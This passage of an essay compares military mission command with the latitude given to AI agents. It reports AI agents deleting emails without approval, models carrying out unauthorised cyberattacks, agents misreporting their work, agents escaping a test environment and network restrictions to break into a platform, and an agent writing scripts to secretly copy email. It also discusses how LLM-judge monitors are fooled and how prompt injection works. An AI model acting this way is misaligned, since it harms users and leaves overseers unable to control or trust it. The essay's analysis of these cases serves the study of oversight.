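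The British Army drew the opposite lesson from the same wars. According to *Brits on a Mission*, it repeatedly concluded that mission command had won its tactical fights in Iraq and Afghanistan and was the only sensible approach for small units scattered among remote bases. Both lessons can be sound, since a platoon in an outpost has to decide when to patrol and whom to talk to, even if it must ask before calling in an airstrike. However, the British were judging their own performance, after campaigns that went badly against opponents with far less firepower.

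Crane defends closer control for a different kind of war. He expects a capable enemy to contest the air, the sea, space and computer networks at once, so that American forces can act only in short windows that several services must open together. He argues that Milley's "disciplined disobedience" could be disastrous there, because a unit that moves on its own may miss the window or close it for others. This is the old argument for the barrage timetable, and it has the same limit, because it applies while the window is open but offers little guidance if the window never opens. Australia's joint doctrine now describes command as a spectrum from prescriptive command to mission command, although the Australian Army Research Centre notes that the army itself still holds to mission command.

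### Will jamming bring delegation back?

Some officers think the next war will force armies to practise mission command because commanders will be cut off from their superiors. Turrell (2023), in *In-Depth Briefing*, reports that the research behind the British Army's new operating concept predicts a more dispersed battlefield and more isolated commanders. He compares them with captains in Nelson's navy, who might wait weeks for an order. He also says that constant awareness of where everyone is and closer legal scrutiny work against delegation.

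Storr thinks headquarters grew partly because they no longer had to move often after the Cold War. He found that naval and amphibious headquarters, which have to stay small, were typically more effective. If missiles and drones force army headquarters to shrink and keep moving, their orders may get shorter.

These are still mostly predictions, and the war in Ukraine only partly supports them. By 2025 both sides were flying drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, and Russian officers were still directing small assault groups by live drone video.

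The war has also made the British less sure of the doctrine. *Brits on a Mission* reports that in March 2025 drafts of new British doctrine were using phrases such as "the relearned primacy of defence", which recall the army that Bagnall set out to change. The article predicts that mission command will survive the debate, with more allowance for simply obeying orders. It notes that nearly all British soldiers with more than fifteen years' service have seen combat, but not in a conventional war, while the generation below them has no such experience and accepts mission command because it has been taught nothing else. Probably few in either group have led a unit under heavy jamming.

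## How much latitude does this record suggest for an AI system carrying out an approved plan?

Several writers now propose directing AI agents by mission command, which Western armies have struggled to practice with people. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a database or the controls of a vehicle, so that it can work through a long task with little supervision. Often a person approves the agent's plan and then turns to something else, so someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do if the plan proves wrong.

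### Proposals to command machines by intent

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal. It calls for a person to command an autonomous weapon by stating the intent and the limits, and to let the machine decide within them. People who debate autonomous weapons have usually asked instead for "meaningful human control", which requires a person who can watch the system and intervene.

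They illustrate this with an invented case. A wounded soldier needs surgery, aircraft cannot reach him, and his commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered track. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 or 3 per cent, so it only reports the change. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when he hears of it.

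The detour would pass the German test for departing from an order, because the tree had blocked the approved route, the commander was out of reach and the patient needed a surgeon. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that all but one of the six principles of mission command they examined, mutual trust, can apply to machines. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker had accepted only one of the six without qualification. But their more favorable conclusion rests partly on an imaginary machine that judges every situation correctly.

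Nichols, a U.S. Air Force officer, wants the Pentagon to put units of AI agents under human commanders and to test whether they carry out the commander's intent when cut off (*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, 2026). His evidence comes from a hobby, running dozens of agents in his basement to find underpriced computer hardware, and he admits that this doesn't translate to combat. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a similar approach for business software. An operator declares an objective and its constraints, such as keeping a payment service available during a sale, and the agents choose the steps.

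Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, are more doubtful. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that these can support only narrow claims about agents. In one of their illustrations, an agent reorders priorities across several headquarters, and an observer who sees only the new priorities cannot tell whether it responded to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. They inferred these difficulties from how agents work and did not test any agents.

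An agent carrying out an approved plan may not be under mission command at all. One complaint in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* is that mission command loses its meaning if commanders delegate only the execution, since even Russian commanders do that. By this standard, because the commander had chosen the route, the evacuation vehicle was under a fairly detailed order with some tolerance.

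### Officers and agents compared

Officers who have trained together can predict what the others will do, but an AI agent's abilities are much harder to predict. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A colonel can assume that a captain who plans a good company attack can also read a map. A superior can't make that kind of assumption about an agent, so he has to test it on each kind of task he means to delegate, and repeat the tests when a new version replaces it.

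Agents can usually restate an instruction correctly, but they don't always follow it. In February 2026 the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory told an agent to suggest which emails she might delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but it started deleting emails from her real one, which was much larger. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the software apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. Unlike Sharon at the Mitla Pass, the agent probably didn't know it was exceeding a limit.

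Agents also exceed limits they can still see. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs its reasoning identified an action as out of scope, then excused it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. MacArthur treated the words "as a matter of policy" in much the same way. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

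SmarterArticles reports a similar result from a broader study, in which researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents acted outside their authority in 19.2 per cent of thousands of test runs. That figure depends on which tasks the researchers chose.

Some people defend the German officer's latitude as fair because he had to answer for departing from an order. Nichols points out that a commander can remove a failed AI agent from a mission but cannot punish it, so the person who fielded it bears all the responsibility. That person has more reason to limit the agent than a general has to limit a captain, who shares the blame.

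The German rule also required a prompt and truthful report. The elder Moltke could rescue Friedrich Karl's attack at Königgrätz because the prince told him about it accurately and at once. Untruthful reporting was one reason OpenAI gave in September 2026 for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in internal tests the model sometimes misreported what it had and had not done, carried on without asking permission, and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

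A superior therefore needs a record that the agent does not write, such as the database's own log of every command. Asking a second AI model to read the agent's explanation is a poor substitute. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the false-positive rate of such judges by up to 90 per cent. Companies can also be slow to report incidents. In a security vendor's list of 59 public incidents, described in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time between an agent's first harmful action and the company's disclosure was 70 days.

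The argument from friction supports latitude only if the subordinate knows more than the superior. An agent inside a computer system can read thousands of log entries while its principal (the person it works for) reads one. But it may know nothing about why the system exists, who depends on it or what a contract says. It can also mistake text it comes across for an instruction, so an outsider can plant orders in a web page or an email.

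Asking for instructions is much easier for most AI agents than it was for Kluck in 1914, since they work in data centres with good connections. The bottleneck is the person who has to answer. Richard and colleagues describe an officer whose system sends him recommendations faster than he can examine them. He approves nearly all of them, so the system is in effect making the decisions. A principal who wants to keep the important decisions therefore has to let the agent make most of the minor ones.

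### When many copies make the same mistake

An army's captains differ from each other, but a company may run hundreds of copies of one model. Suppose ten migrations in one night each meet an unforeseen problem, and whoever is in charge of each has a 10 per cent chance of handling it disastrously. Ten engineers who judge independently will cause one disaster a night on average, and the chance that all ten fail on the same night is one in ten billion. Ten copies that always reason alike will also average one disaster a night, but they will all fail together on about one night in ten and cause no disasters on the others.

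Real copies probably fall between these extremes, but a great many can go wrong together. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Eastern Eye reports that, according to OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents were involved. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Nichols mentions an advantage of the similarity. Once engineers find a flaw in one copy, they can look for it and correct it in all of them, whereas the German army could not retrain every ambitious general after dealing with Steinmetz.

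### A database migration at night

Suppose an engineer approves an agent's plan to move a company's customer records to a new server between one and five on a Sunday morning. She has written that the purpose is to stop paying for the old server without any customer losing service. The plan lists four programs that use the old server. At ten past two the agent finds a fifth, undocumented program that is writing new records there every few seconds.

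Under the German test, the agent first asks whether the conditions behind the order still hold. They don't, because the plan assumed a complete list. The agent then asks what the engineer would have ordered if she had known the list was incomplete, and the answer differs from step to step.

| Step in the plan | Would she still order it? | Can anyone undo it? | Without an answer, the agent should |
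|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records to the new server | Yes | Yes | Carry on |
| Switch the four programs to the new server | Doubtful, since the fifth may share their records | Yes, but less easily as the two sets of records diverge | Wait |
| Shut down the old server | No | Yes, but the fifth program fails in the meantime | Wait |
| Erase the old server | No | No | Wait for a new approval |

If the engineer is on call and answers within ten minutes, the agent has to ask her, as a German officer would. If she is asleep until eight, the agent has lost contact in a changed situation, but the German rule also requires urgency, and there is little here. Missing the deadline would mean another weekend's work and another week's rent. If that comes to $2,000, and cutting off a live system would cost $200,000, shutting down the server on schedule makes sense only if the chance that the fifth program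 matters is below 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, going ahead would cost $10,000 on average.

In this case the greatest danger comes from following the approved plan to the end, so the agent needs standing permission to do less than the plan says, but not more. It might work out how to connect the fifth program to the new server, and that would serve the stated purpose. But the program may belong to another department or firm, and the engineer may have no authority over it. Like the neighbouring army at the Marne, the program's owner is relying on something that is about to move. The German rule does not require a subordinate to consider his neighbours, so whoever instructs the agent has to add that requirement.

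Waiting can also be unsafe. If the agent discovers the fifth program after it has switched two of the four, new orders go to one server while the warehouse still reads the other, and the error grows with each order. Monash faced a similar problem before Hamel, when pulling out the Americans at the last moment would have left gaps in his line. A good plan therefore marks the points where the agent can safely stop and includes steps for returning to the last one.

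Agents have already kept working through changes like this. Nichols recounts that three of Anthropic's evaluations caused real-world incidents because a set-up mistake had given the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. Evidence that their orders rested on a false assumption should have been enough reason for the models to stop and report.

### Wide or narrow latitude?

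Hepworth and colleagues argue for wide latitude because constant supervision is slow and unreliable. A machine that waits for a person at every step loses the speed that made it worth using, and one that depends on a continuous radio link fails when an enemy jams it. In civilian work the better argument is that scripts are brittle. An agent can at least notice the fifth program, whereas a conventional migration script would have either halted at the first unexpected error or, if there was no error, shut the program down without noticing it.

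The model of the company on the road also seems to support wide latitude, but only if the superior knows the size of his subordinate's bias and small errors do little harm. Neither assumption is safe for an AI system, because the institute's figures for unsanctioned attacks rose more than fourfold between two OpenAI models, and a mistaken deletion may be permanent.

Developers cannot easily train the problem away. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the shelved model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, but worse at staying in scope. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance was hard to strike. Dayan faced the same choice with his officers and preferred the stallion he had to restrain to the mule he had to prod. For work on a live database, an agent that needs prodding is the better choice, because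 its usual failure is a delay of one night.

The record supports giving an AI agent wide latitude over method when its actions are reversible and affect only what its principal controls. Otherwise, it should ask, and if nobody answers, it should return to a safe stopping point. It should be allowed to depart further from the plan only when waiting is dangerous, as with the wounded soldier, and when its principal has decided in advance how far it may go.

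Instructions alone will not hold an agent to this. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report, describes several American banks restricting what their agents can reach, which credentials they hold and how long they may work. These limits resemble the ceiling in the road model, except that a company commander could walk across a line on the map, whereas an agent usually cannot open a database without the password. Richard and colleagues think testers can support a claim that software will check an agent's riskiest actions against fixed rules before they take effect, but they are much less confident about any general claim that an agent understands its mission. Technical limits fail too, as OpenAI found in September 2026 when an agent in training got through a gap in its network restrictions.

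### Fear and the cost of stopping

Fear explains many of the officers' decisions in this history. Kirponos waited for written confirmation at Kiev because Stalin had shot a general for retreating, and American captains certified training they had not held. An AI agent has no career or life to lose, so its superior need not worry that fear will make it passive, but he cannot count on fear to restrain it either. Armies are usually advised to get honest reports by promising not to punish bad news. That will not work with an agent, because GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work when it had no punishment to avoid.

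For an AI system, training has to do what punishment does in an army, and its effects can be surprising. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

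The other major difference is that a machine can often stop without doing much harm. German officers learned that doing nothing was worse than doing the wrong thing, which made sense for a company under fire with an enemy about to counterattack. Most agents face no enemy, and a migration can wait a few days. But someone has to be able to stop the agent. The Meta director could not halt hers from her phone and had to run to the computer. In the September incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Stopping an agent also becomes more disruptive once a business depends on it, so some of the banks are preparing backup plans to keep operating if they have to shut one down.
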